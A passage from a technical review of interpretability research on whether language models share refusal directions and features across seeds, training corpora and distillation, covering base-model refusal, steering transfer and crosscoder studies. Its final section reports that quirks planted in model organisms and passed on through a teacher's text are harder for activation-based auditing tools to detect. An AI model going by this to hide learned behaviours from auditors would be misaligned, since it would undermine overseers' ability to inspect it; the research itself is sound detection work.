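| Variant | Main sources of instruction data | Instruction stage | Preference stage | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
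|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety while learning from two teachers. The loss was largest, at nearly 80 per cent, on questions about values and common misconceptions. Preventing Think from writing out its reasoning lowered its accuracy on many tasks but did not restore the variety. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the model learned from its data rather than from the format of its replies.

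RL-Zero, which imitated no teacher's answers, kept nearly all of its variety. Copying teachers may therefore cause the narrowing, but RL-Zero may also have kept its variety because its training changed the model much less on some tasks. In creative writing, a judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97 per cent for Think and Instruct.

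Instruct is also not an independent case, because Ai2 started Instruct's instruction stage from the weights Think had after its own. Instruct had therefore already learned from QwQ and R1 before it was trained on the OpenAI data. Only RL-Zero branches off from the other two at the base model.

These measurements compare each model only with itself, and they cover outputs, not internal directions. Think and Instruct ended up with almost equally narrow sets of answers, but the study doesn't report whether the answers were the same. Matching answers could come from the common base model or the common first stage, while different answers would mean that each model had narrowed towards its own teachers, which would be better evidence that teachers have distinctive effects. Comparing refusal directions across the same checkpoints would test this inside the models.

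### Base models trained before ChatGPT

If a direction is already present in a base model, the developer's post-training didn't create it. The base model may still have inherited it from another chat model through its pretraining data. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and later web pages include many transcripts in which a chatbot apologises and declines a request. A base model trained on those pages may have learned its refusal direction from them.

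A developer can also put chat data into pretraining deliberately, as readers pointed out in the comments on *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. They quoted Alibaba's report on Qwen2, which describes adding instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining corpus, and suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. They also pointed out that Google filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's corpus. Kissane and colleagues found the chat model's refusal direction already at work in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Qwen3's base model also refused 17 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the comparison of post-training methods, far more than Gemma's. Training on chat data could explain this, although other causes are possible.

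LLaMA 1 7B avoids most of this problem. Meta collected all of the model's web text before November 2022, and the remaining sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain many chatbot refusals. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse more. A model can therefore learn to refuse from text that contains almost no ChatGPT output.

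But LLaMA 1 and its chat version, Vicuna, refused differently. LLaMA 1 tended to give short, blunt replies, or to say that it didn't understand or didn't know how, which Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals. Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding the direction from the base model often produced incompetent refusals, and a single direction did not appear to control refusal in the base model as it did in Vicuna.

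Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so comparing it with its base model partly means comparing refusals learned from human text with refusals learned from ChatGPT. In Qwen and Gemma, many of the base model's refusals already resembled a chat model's, as one would expect if chatbot text in pretraining had taught them to refuse this way and post-training had only strengthened the tendency.

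Newer models may also simply be better. LLaMA 1's completions were often poor, and it sometimes just repeated the instruction. Qwen 1.5 0.5B did better with about a fourteenth as many parameters, so size can't be the reason, but training methods had improved in the meantime. The study compares one model from before ChatGPT with two from after it, each by a different company, so it can't separate the date of the corpus from everything else that changed, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge.

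Results from two more models support the narrower claim that refusal can predate ChatGPT. One of the researchers tested Pythia 12B, whose training corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when given Vicuna's introduction, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were also incompetent. The post also cites Qi and colleagues, who had earlier found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022.

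The jump from 13 to 100 per cent shows that a base model's refusal rate means little by itself. A base model continues the text it receives, so a conversation with a polite assistant may make a refusal more likely whatever the request. One commenter suggested that a "henchman" would be less scrupulous than an assistant. Arthur Conmy, one of the study's four researchers, guessed that apologies such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common online. If so, people would have written most of the refusals that LLaMA 1 imitates, many of them because they couldn't answer a question.

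The Pythia test counted refusals but didn't compare directions. To find out whether the harm direction predates chatbots, researchers would need to compute it in Pythia and LLaMA 1 and test it on harmful and harmless requests that are equally likely to draw an "I don't know". A model trained only on historical text would be a stricter test, because its training data would contain no text from chatbots or modern help forums. But if its harm direction gave different results from a modern model's on drug requests, for example, the difference could just reflect older ideas of harm.

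The date of the training data also matters for the Assistant Axis. Both base models that Lu and colleagues steered came out in 2024, so they could have learned to link helpfulness with professional calm from chatbot text. Their completions about therapists and consultants suggest that they learned it from human writing, since a model imitating chatbot transcripts would be more likely to say that its job is to assist users. Applying the same method to LLaMA 1 and its chat version, Vicuna, would be a better test.

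## Pretraining experiments that vary the seed and the corpus

Researchers can't retrain LLaMA 1 on different text to see whether it would still refuse harmful requests, but they can train much smaller models from scratch and control how those models differ. They can change the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text, or change the corpus. The models share no weights and have no deliberate teacher, so any similarity that remains after both changes is the least confounded evidence for convergent learning.

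Changing the seed is a weaker test than changing the corpus. Ten runs with different seeds on a corpus full of Kestrel's answers about locks would agree with one another because they had all inherited Kestrel's habit. Researchers could train two models on corpus A and two on corpus B, with a different seed for each model. If the similarity score is 0.9 both within and across corpora, changing the corpus made no difference to the score. If the score across corpora is only 0.6, much of the agreement between seeds depended on the particular text.

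Disagreement between seeds is easier to interpret than agreement. If two runs on identical text develop different features, there is little reason to expect two companies' models to converge on the same features independently, unless larger models behave differently.

Models may remain similar in three ways when the seed or corpus changes. They may share a coarse geometry, arranging inputs in roughly the same way. They may share individual features, so that a unit in one model responds to the same inputs as a unit in the other. Or a direction may have the same causal use in both, so that adding it to either model's activations changes the outputs in the same way. Shared geometry does not guarantee that a direction has the same causal use in both models, because two runs can arrange requests identically in different coordinates.

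### PolyPythias and DataDecide

Two public suites of small base models make these experiments practical. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine runs with new seeds for each of five Pythia models. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) trained models of Ai2's OLMo design on 25 corpora.

| | PolyPythias | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between models | Size and seed | Size, seed and corpus |
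| Number of models | 50 (five sizes, ten seeds) | 1,050 (14 sizes, three seeds, 25 corpora) |
| Parameters | 14 million to 410 million | 4 million to 1 billion |
| Training text | The Pile, about 300 billion tokens of English | Up to 100 billion tokens |

Each new seed in PolyPythias changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a difference between two runs can't be attributed to either one alone. In DataDecide, only the largest models have three complete runs. At the other sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the training.

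The 25 corpora in DataDecide are far from independent. Several come from Common Crawl, four are versions of one corpus, Dolma, with parts such as computer code or Reddit posts removed, and three are blends of Dolma with another corpus in the suite. Two models trained on different corpora may therefore have many of the same pages in their training data. One of the corpora, C4, comes from an April 2019 crawl, so models trained on it could be used to test whether a harm direction forms without chatbot text.

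Magnusson and colleagues built the DataDecide suite to find out which corpus gives the best benchmark scores, and did not compare activations. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave some of these models identical safety post-training. They found that the requests a model refused depended much more on its pretraining run than on its corpus. The correlation was 0.98 between copies of one run, 0.81 when only the seed differed, and 0.78 when both the seed and the corpus differed.

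### When seeds agree

Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of the PolyPythias models to detect seven properties of text, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. At each model size, the classifiers did about equally well whatever the seed, and their scores rose at about the same points in training. The researchers conclude that representations stay similar across seeds. The scores show that each run contains the information, but two runs could score equally well without storing it in corresponding directions. The researchers measured angles between classifiers only for successive checkpoints of the same run.

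Runs with similar scores often gave different answers. On science questions, agreement between a run with a new seed and the original run was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers. Their training loss spiked and their accuracy fell, but their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before the drop in accuracy. A researcher who trains only one model per corpus could mistake an outlier's behavior for an effect of the corpus.

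Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied when in training the runs agree. For each PolyPythias size, they measured the average KL divergence between five seeds' next-token probabilities on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Similarity went through four phases.

| Training steps | Similarity between seeds | State of the models |
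|---|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | Hardly changes | They give every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | They learn how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | They begin to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly | They begin to reuse patterns from earlier in the same text |

Predictions improved throughout training, even while models trained from different seeds were becoming less similar. Better prediction therefore doesn't always make models more alike, contrary to a simple reading of the platonic representation hypothesis. As the hypothesis predicts, larger models converged again faster in the last phase, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started.

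Agreement also depended on the token. By the end of training, models with different seeds gave similar probabilities to frequent tokens and to function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they were less alike than before training. How a model treats a harmful request probably depends more on words like "poison" than on words like "of", so an average over all tokens may overstate how similarly the models treat such requests. However, the study compared outputs, and two models that differ in how likely they are to write "poison" may still represent a request containing it in similar ways.

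### Same geometry, different coordinates

In several experiments on activations, changing the seed did not change the broad arrangement. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, measured how much each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) helped or hindered the prediction of particular tokens. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns close together. Across four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model, the same kinds of token, such as numbers and brackets, tended to appear in the same parts of the map. The maps also developed similarly during training, though they were not identical.

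McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared the activation coordinates of nine Pythia 70M models trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another's middle-layer activations worse than guessing the average would. After McCann aligned each pair of models with a single fitted rotation, the autoencoder recovered between 85 and 99 per cent of the variation. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so the coordinates of two runs had no special relation to each other, even though both runs had learned from the same corpus.

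A high score after rotation is good evidence that the two models share a coarse geometry, but weaker evidence that they share features, because it could mean mainly that their activations vary most along matching directions. In a much smaller model, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and pattern of variation as the real activations, and it recovered 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the noise.

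McCann also reports that at the middle layers of Pythia 70M, before any rotation, at least 99 per cent of dictionary entries had a counterpart pointing in a similar direction in another seed's dictionary. Close matches between learned directions should be very rare if the two spaces differ by a random rotation. They may have occurred because the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and many entries hardly moved during training. Whatever the cause, matching dictionary entries are not enough to show that two models share features.

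A better test is whether matching features respond to the same text. After rotation, the responses of matching features in two seeds had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5, compared with at most 8 per cent without the rotation.

### Individual features

Researchers can compare hidden units without a rotation, because each unit computes its own number and they can check which inputs raise it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared the units of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the units consistently responded to the same inputs as a unit in the other models. Most of these had a clear interpretation.

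*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, which are shared between models, through the training of five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. Removing a neuron from one model at a time doesn't test whether the same change would have the same effect on two models.

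The models may have more than a few per cent of their concepts in common even though few of their units match, because a model can spread one concept over many units, and two seeds can spread it differently. Sparse autoencoders could find such concepts, but separately trained ones find partly different features even in the same model, as Ognev and colleagues noted. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds.

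Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear from one autoencoder to the next contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving predictions. The other features mostly respond to rare surface details of the text and have little effect individually. Together, though, they lie in small subspaces that do reappear, and each autoencoder divides these subspaces differently. Comparing subspaces between models would therefore be fairer than counting matching features.

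### Directions that steer

The claim that models share a refusal direction is a claim about causal use, the kind of claim with the least evidence. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one seed of Pythia 70M. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations on two groups of 20 sentences, the same method Arditi and colleagues used for refusal. McCann then added the vectors, unchanged, to the activations of other seeds.

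The vectors disturbed the other seeds' predictions between 1.8 and 10 times as much as the original's. This doesn't show that the vectors worked on the other seeds, because the experiment measured how far the predictions moved, not whether they became, for example, more positive, and a vector that points in an arbitrary direction can disturb a model severely. In a small model whose seeds shared their input and output weights, one of three vectors did work almost equally well across seeds, because the shared weights had fixed its direction in advance.

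These results support treating a direction that works in another model without translation as evidence of shared weights, because separate runs did not learn the same coordinates even with the same corpus and architecture. McCann argues that steering vectors would also transfer under a rotation, but these steering experiments moved them unrotated. The best evidence for McCann's claim comes from Murphy and Brostow, who steered released base models from different families with translated directions, though those models' corpora probably overlap.

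All the Pythia results come from one independent researcher's preprint and from models with 70 million parameters.

### Changing the text

Many studies train models on different corpora, but usually to find which corpus works best. For example, *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025) used seven corpora and found that, for tasks in a specialised field, a small corpus from that field often gave representations as good as those from a much larger general corpus. This does not show that the representations were similar, because different representations can be equally good.

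In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) compared models' internals directly. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or German. They then tested whether learning the second language changed how a model represents English concepts. For example, "wedding dress" might be closer to "red" in one model and to "white" in another.

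For each pair of models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red against white or individualism against collectivism. They subtracted the average difference between English-only models with different seeds, so a result of zero means that adding the second language made no more difference than changing the seed.

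| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Non-overlapping English documents |
|---|---|---|
| The amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

These are medians over the eight languages. The differences were above zero for every language in every comparison, and were largest in the middle layers, where researchers often look for refusal directions. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language.

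Using separate English documents had no consistent effect, making the median difference slightly larger in one row and smaller in the other. This comparison is close to the thought experiment in which Plover learns from a new corpus of the same kind, and it suggests that the particular documents mattered little. The kind of text mattered more, since adding another language moved English concepts more than a new seed did. But both sets of English documents came from the same source, so they probably shared its patterns.

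The size of the difference also depends on the measure. Disagreement about each concept's 25 nearest neighbours exceeded the seed level by only about 0.015, roughly as much as it varied between comparisons. The bilingual and English-only models therefore had much the same neighbourhoods but placed concepts differently along the chosen contrasts. The researchers trained each bilingual model with only one seed, so an unlucky run could distort the result for one language, though probably not for all eight. They didn't test harmfulness. If harm is partly a matter of law and custom, as the theory of shared grammar would allow, a second training language may change how models represent it more than it changed the neighbourhoods, as happened with these cultural contrasts.

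### Models with different tasks and one world

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided natural language to have complete control over what the models had in common. The world consisted of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The seven tasks were geometric, such as finding the distance between two cities or determining whether two line segments cross. The models saw only the answers and numbered labels for the cities, never the coordinates.

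Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The distance task produced thread-like shapes and the angle task produced a flat surface, and even models trained on the same task with different seeds could differ considerably. Nearly all of these models did their own task accurately, so high accuracy alone did not make their internal representations similar.

Training each model on several tasks made the models' internal representations more similar. Park compared models that shared no tasks, training examples or teacher. For example, one had learned to compute distances and triangle areas for a set of cities, and another had learned angles and perimeters. Average CKA rose as the number of tasks per model went from one to two, and was around 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 for two or three tasks. This directly supports the task-generality argument of Huh and colleagues, since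 each extra task rules out some of the ways a model could arrange the cities internally.

Models trained only on the crossing task could not learn it, and their CKA with other models was close to zero, but the task became learnable when Park paired it with any other. Models could learn the distance task alone, but it gave the arrangement least like the others. Its effect reappeared when Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic.

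After fine-tuning on angle questions about the new cities, the model could use them in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distance questions it could use them only for distance. When Park fine-tuned on distance and a second task together, the results were worse than with the better of the two tasks alone, and the errors in locating the new cities from the activations were nearly ten times as large as when distance was left out. A model that had seen the new cities from the start of pretraining placed them correctly, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

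Convergence during pretraining may therefore not extend to what a model learns afterwards. Two companies could start from base models that represent harm similarly, but fine-tune them in different ways, so that the models store new rules about refusal in unrelated places. Park's experiment shows that a model can learn new facts without adding them to the arrangement it shares with other models, but it doesn't show that refusal training has this effect.

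The setting also makes convergence more likely, because every task depends on the same two coordinates for each city. In contrast, no small set of numbers determines whether people consider a request harmful.

### How far the evidence reaches

Controlled experiments have answered some combinations of change and outcome much better than others.

| | New seed, same corpus | Different training data |
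|---|---|---|
| **Coarse geometry** | Similar after a rotation | Similar in synthetic worlds and invented languages; in small models of real text, neighbourhoods are similar but some associations move |
| **Individual features** | A minority match | Not established |
| **Causal use of a direction** | Fails without translation | Not established |

The invented languages come from Doshi and colleagues, whose models matched even though they shared no words. The two empty results in the right-hand column are for the kind of similarity that models would need in order to share a refusal direction.

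Experiments with separate data have so far been either synthetic or very small. Mukherjee and colleagues' English-only models were trained on 50 to 100 million tokens, compared with 300 billion for each Pythia model. At larger scales, researchers no longer control how much the models' training data overlaps. Most of the large language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* draw on Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia. Its comparisons between language and vision models avoid most of the overlap, but they can't test concepts such as refusal, which vision models don't have.

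Similarity between seeds also depends on the training schedule. *Unraveling Syntax* trained models on artificial grammars. Some trained on the full grammar from the start, and others began with one part of it. With the same total amount of training, the models that began with one part had more similar activations across seeds, even on sentences from the full grammar. A developer with a different schedule might therefore not get the same high similarity between seeds.

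Of the models in these experiments, only those of Chang and colleagues had any post-training, and their refusals are weak evidence about their activations. The rest are base models with at most a billion parameters, and most are much smaller. The larger PolyPythias models agreed more across seeds, so full-sized models may converge more than these, though perhaps not by much, given the plateau that Murphy and Brostow found.

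## Distillation experiments that look inside the student

Distillation experiments can test directly whether training a student to copy a teacher's outputs moves the student's internal representations towards the teacher's. The pretraining experiments could not test this directly because none of their models learned from another model's outputs.

If the student moves, comparing it with a matched control such as Osprey can show whether it picked up something specific to its teacher or only became more capable.

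Published studies mostly leave Osprey out. They compare the distilled student with its earlier self, or with a student that had no teacher.

### Image classifiers that copy a teacher's probabilities

The clearest report of a student moving towards its teacher comes from image classifiers. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students with the same architecture on the same pictures. One student in each pair learned from the correct labels, and the other from the probabilities that a teacher gave to every class. The teacher had the same architecture and had learned from the labels on a larger set of pictures. The researchers varied the fraction of the data that the students saw and repeated each run with five random seeds.

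They then measured CKA between each student's final internal representation and the teacher's. The distilled students were more similar to the teacher than the label-trained ones, especially when the students had little training data. The distilled students never saw the teacher's activations, so training on its output probabilities was enough to make them more similar.

The students of one teacher also resembled each other. The researchers trained six small networks from three different starting points on the same small share of the CIFAR-10 images. Three were trained by distillation and three on labels. The three distilled networks resembled each other more than any other pair did. Heron and Plover would be comparable to these distilled networks if both had learned from Kestrel.

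But the distilled students were also far more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the accuracy gap was widest when the students were trained on a tenth of the data.

| Share of the data | Accuracy when trained on labels | Accuracy when distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

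A network that gets 61 per cent of pictures right may resemble the teacher more than one that gets 35 per cent right, however it was trained. The gains in accuracy and CKA rose together across data fractions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distillation from that of higher accuracy. A fairer comparison would match the distilled student trained on a tenth of the data with the label-trained student given 40 per cent of the data, which is slightly more accurate. If the distilled student were still closer to the teacher, accuracy couldn't be the reason.

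In one test, raising the distillation temperature made students more accurate on new pictures, but they agreed with the teacher less often on the training pictures. A higher temperature flattens the teacher's probabilities so that unlikely classes count for more.

The study also tested students that saw only the teacher's top answer, as in most distillation between competing companies. These students lost much of the accuracy gain. That test didn't measure CKA, so it's unclear whether training on top answers alone also made the students less similar to the teacher internally.

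### Where the match disappears

Teacher and student matched in how they arranged pictures, but not in their coordinates. When Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the networks unit by unit, distilled students matched the teacher no better than students trained on labels. In one architecture, the distilled students scored 0.40 to 0.49 and the label-trained ones 0.51 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match. In the other, the distilled students scored about 0.78 and the label-trained ones about 0.84. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial weights made little difference. Copying outputs therefore doesn't seem to give a student its teacher's coordinates.

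Language models gave a different result, even for the overall arrangement of representations. Among small GPT-type models trained on books, the distilled student often had a lower CKA with the teacher than a student trained on the books alone did.

They suggest that distillation may work differently in language. But the image tests paired networks of the same size, while the language test used a 24-layer teacher with 336 million parameters and a four-layer student with 67 million. The mismatch in depth could be responsible instead.

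Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that neural collapse could explain the difference between the image classifiers and the language models, though they have not yet tested this. Neural collapse is the tendency of a well-trained image classifier to gather all the pictures of one class near a single point and to space these points evenly. Two classifiers that both do this will arrange pictures in much the same way. The language models had to predict about 16,000 possible tokens from a representation with 1,024 dimensions, which is too few to space the tokens out like this.

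### New features in distilled reasoning models

Chat models need a closer look than one similarity score. DeepSeek made a series of small reasoning models by fine-tuning other developers' models, including Alibaba's Qwen, on reasoning text that R1 had written. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three of the Qwen versions, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with the models they came from. For each pair they trained a crosscoder, in which every feature has one output vector per model. The lengths of the two vectors show which model uses the feature:

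score = |*d*(distilled)| / (|*d*(base)| + |*d*(distilled)|).

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, and a score near 1 means only the distilled model has it.

Most features scored close to 0.5. A few belonged mainly to the distilled model, including one for catching a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and one for checking a calculation. The average score was highest in the 14B model, which suggests that larger students gain more features of their own.

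Removing features more associated with the distilled model made that model less likely to write words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", while the base model hardly changed. Strengthening a single feature made the distilled model reason at great length about "What is 5-1?".

Distillation on R1's text changed the student's internals, but the study didn't compare them with R1's, so it can't show that they became more like R1's. A model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, might also develop a "wait" feature.

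Another test points towards general ability. In well-organised representations, the step from "man" to "woman" should match the step from "king" to "queen". The 14B distilled model did better than its base model on every type of word relation tested, while the 1.5B distilled model generally did worse than its own base. Better-organised representations are expected in a better model and are not specific to R1.

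### On-policy distillation, feature by feature

In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a 1.5B reasoning model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. This student was the same model that Baek and Tegmark had studied as the result of distillation. Each copy had a different teacher, which scored the student's own attempts token by token. For each copy, they built a crosscoder on middle-layer activations from the teacher as well as from the student before and after training.

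A feature counted as the teacher's own if the teacher's output vector made up more than half of the combined length of the feature's three output vectors, after adjusting for the models' widths.

| Teacher | Relation to the student | The teacher's own features | How many of these the student gained | Share of the accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL 1.5B | The student itself after reinforcement learning | 0 | None to gain | 80% |
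| Skywork 7B | Larger, with reinforcement learning | 42 | 0 | 26% |
| R1-Distill 7B | Larger | 30 | 0 | 9% |

For the features that belonged to the two larger teachers, the student's share of the length was 0.19 before and after distillation, and no single feature's share moved by more than 0.015. The student didn't gain or lose other kinds of features either. Across three million tokens, no feature fired ten times in one version of the student and never in the other. More than 98 per cent of the frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than a fifth. Yu and colleagues conclude that the student learns new ways to use the features it already shares with its teacher.

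This is good evidence about a short course of distillation in mathematics, but it's weaker evidence that students never acquire a teacher's features. Many of the larger teachers' own features responded to things like film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts, which a student is unlikely to learn from training on mathematics. When the teacher was the 7B model distilled from R1, the student's next-token probabilities moved only about a tenth as far as with the JustRL teacher, so there was almost nothing to find. The crosscoders left about a fifth of the variation in the student's activations unexplained, and that part could contain small new features.

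The student and its teachers also shared most of their features before the experiment began, because all were Qwen models that had learned reasoning from R1.

In the JustRL case, the student does move towards its teacher. The features that changed most responded to words where a chain of reasoning picks its next step.

| Feature responds to | Change in the student's firing rate | Difference between the teacher and the original student |
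|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So", "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe", "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

The student ended up close to the teacher on all three firing rates. Greater ability could still be the cause, because any training that makes a small model better at mathematics might also make it second-guess itself less often. Yu and colleagues measured these rates only in the JustRL teacher, because their method needs a teacher whose activations have the same width as the student's. A second 1.5B model that was equally good at mathematics but had not taught the student would have served as the control.

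### What the warm-up stage changes

Before on-policy distillation, developers often run a warm-up in which the student learns to imitate answers that the teacher wrote. This warm-up is hard-label distillation, so it is the part of the experiment closest to what companies allegedly do with one another's models.

Yu and colleagues tested the warm-up on a different pair of models, a 1.7B Qwen3 base model learning from a 4B Qwen3 model that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The warm-up used only 704 worked answers. On three sets of competition problems, the student's average accuracy rose from 9.7 to 17.6 per cent with on-policy distillation alone, and to 22.0 per cent with the warm-up first. The teacher scored 36.3 per cent.

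Again the student gained none of the teacher's features. A crosscoder of the two models found 24 features specific to the teacher before the warm-up and 25 after it. The warm-up did change how often the student used the features they shared. It moved these firing rates in the same direction as on-policy distillation did, and about half as far. More than half of the warm-up's total effect lay outside that direction, and this part remained after the later training. It mostly involved features for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. These seem to reflect the teacher's style more than its ability, although a base model would have to learn some conversation format from any teacher.

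To test whether the warm-up's feature changes mattered, the researchers added them to the activations of a student that had skipped the warm-up, without changing its weights. Its accuracy rose from 18.6 to 21.3 per cent. Subtracting the same changes from a student that had done the warm-up lowered its accuracy from 21.9 to 19.2 per cent. Neither effect appeared when the researchers assigned the changes to the wrong features. The benefit therefore depends on which features change, but a different teacher of the same quality might have changed the same ones.

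Baek and Tegmark found new features after distillation, while Yu and colleagues found none. The two results can both be right, because a Qwen model that had never learned from R1 had more to acquire than one that already had. Yu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on solutions written by a separate, stronger model produced many new features, and they limit their conclusion to warm-ups on answers from the same teacher used in the later distillation.

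Part of the difference may come from the method. Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoder with a penalty on feature activity that can make shared features look as if they belong to one model, so some of their "unique" reasoning features may have been present, more weakly, in the base model. Yu and colleagues used a design that avoids this problem.

The relevant experiment for a company that collects millions of answers from another developer's model would train a student for a long time on hard labels from an unrelated teacher. Baek and Tegmark's students were trained in a way closer to this than Yu and colleagues' were.

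### Word combinations that drive the answer

Models can also be compared by which parts of a prompt their answers depend on. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures interactions, the effects that words have in combination but not separately. For example, the correct continuation of "I am a green hand means that I am a" is "beginner", which neither "green" nor "hand" suggests alone.

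Let *v* be the model's score for the correct answer, defined as the logarithm of its odds, when only certain words are visible. The interaction between the two words is

*I*(green, hand) = *v*(both) − *v*(green only) − *v*(hand only) + *v*(neither).

If the score is 1 with both words visible, −3 with either word alone and −4 with neither, the interaction is 1 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 3. The same calculation works for every set of words, so a ten-word prompt has 1,023 interactions.

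The researchers tried six distillation methods on students from three families. For each prompt, they took the strongest tenth of the interactions in the teacher and in the student, and counted how many were in both lists. Two random lists would overlap by 10 per cent.

| Student and teacher | Overlap before distillation | Overlap after distillation, by method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B and 1.5B | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
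| OPT 1.3B and 13B | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| LLaMA 7B and 13B | 21.4% | 21.6–31.6% |

Overlap increased in 17 of the 18 cases. With the method that uses only text written by the teacher, the gain was about seven points for GPT-2, four and a half for OPT and almost nothing for LLaMA.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as the student learning the teacher's interactions while discarding others. But they compare the student before and after distillation, so they can't rule out that the overlap rose because the student got better at the task. The score measures how likely the model is to give the *correct* answer, and any model that gets better at this prompt has to learn that "green" and "hand" belong together. An equally good model from another developer might show the same rise in overlap with the teacher.

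The results for different types of interaction fit that explanation. After distillation, student and teacher overlapped more on interactions between a few words than on those between many. The researchers regard the simple interactions as general knowledge and the complex ones as mostly noise. General knowledge is what capable models are most likely to share, so the increase in overlap is little evidence that the student picked up the teacher's peculiarities.

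The study also trained a student on the same data without a teacher, and the comparison showed that distillation concentrates a model's answers on fewer interactions than ordinary fine-tuning does. Measuring that student's overlap with the teacher would show how much of the rise in overlap comes from the data.

### The same behaviour with a fainter trace

Greater ability can't explain the result if what the student learns has nothing to do with ability. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a quirk so they can test tools for finding it. The quirks were belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian dishes, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military conversation.

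The researchers planted the quirks in two small models, Ai2's OLMo 2 1B and Google's Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods. Each model with a quirk then acted as a teacher and wrote answers, and a clean copy of the other model learned from them as its student. The researchers used different architectures for teacher and student to avoid subliminal learning. They also adjusted the training so that each student showed its quirk about as often as its teacher did.

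They then tried to identify the quirk from the activations alone. Their main tool was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. It examined how the activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk had changed since before the quirk training.

| How the model got its quirk | How often the oracle led to the right quirk |
|---|---|
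| Direct training | 41.1% |
| Answers written by a teacher, all students | 16.3% |
| – Teacher had trained on example answers | 28.9% |
| – Teacher had trained on documents describing the quirk | 21.7% |
| – Teacher had trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The students were harder to read than directly trained models of the same architecture, for every quirk and in both architectures. Three other tools, tried on some of the students, gave similar results. So a behaviour learned from a teacher's text does not necessarily leave the same internal trace as one trained in directly.

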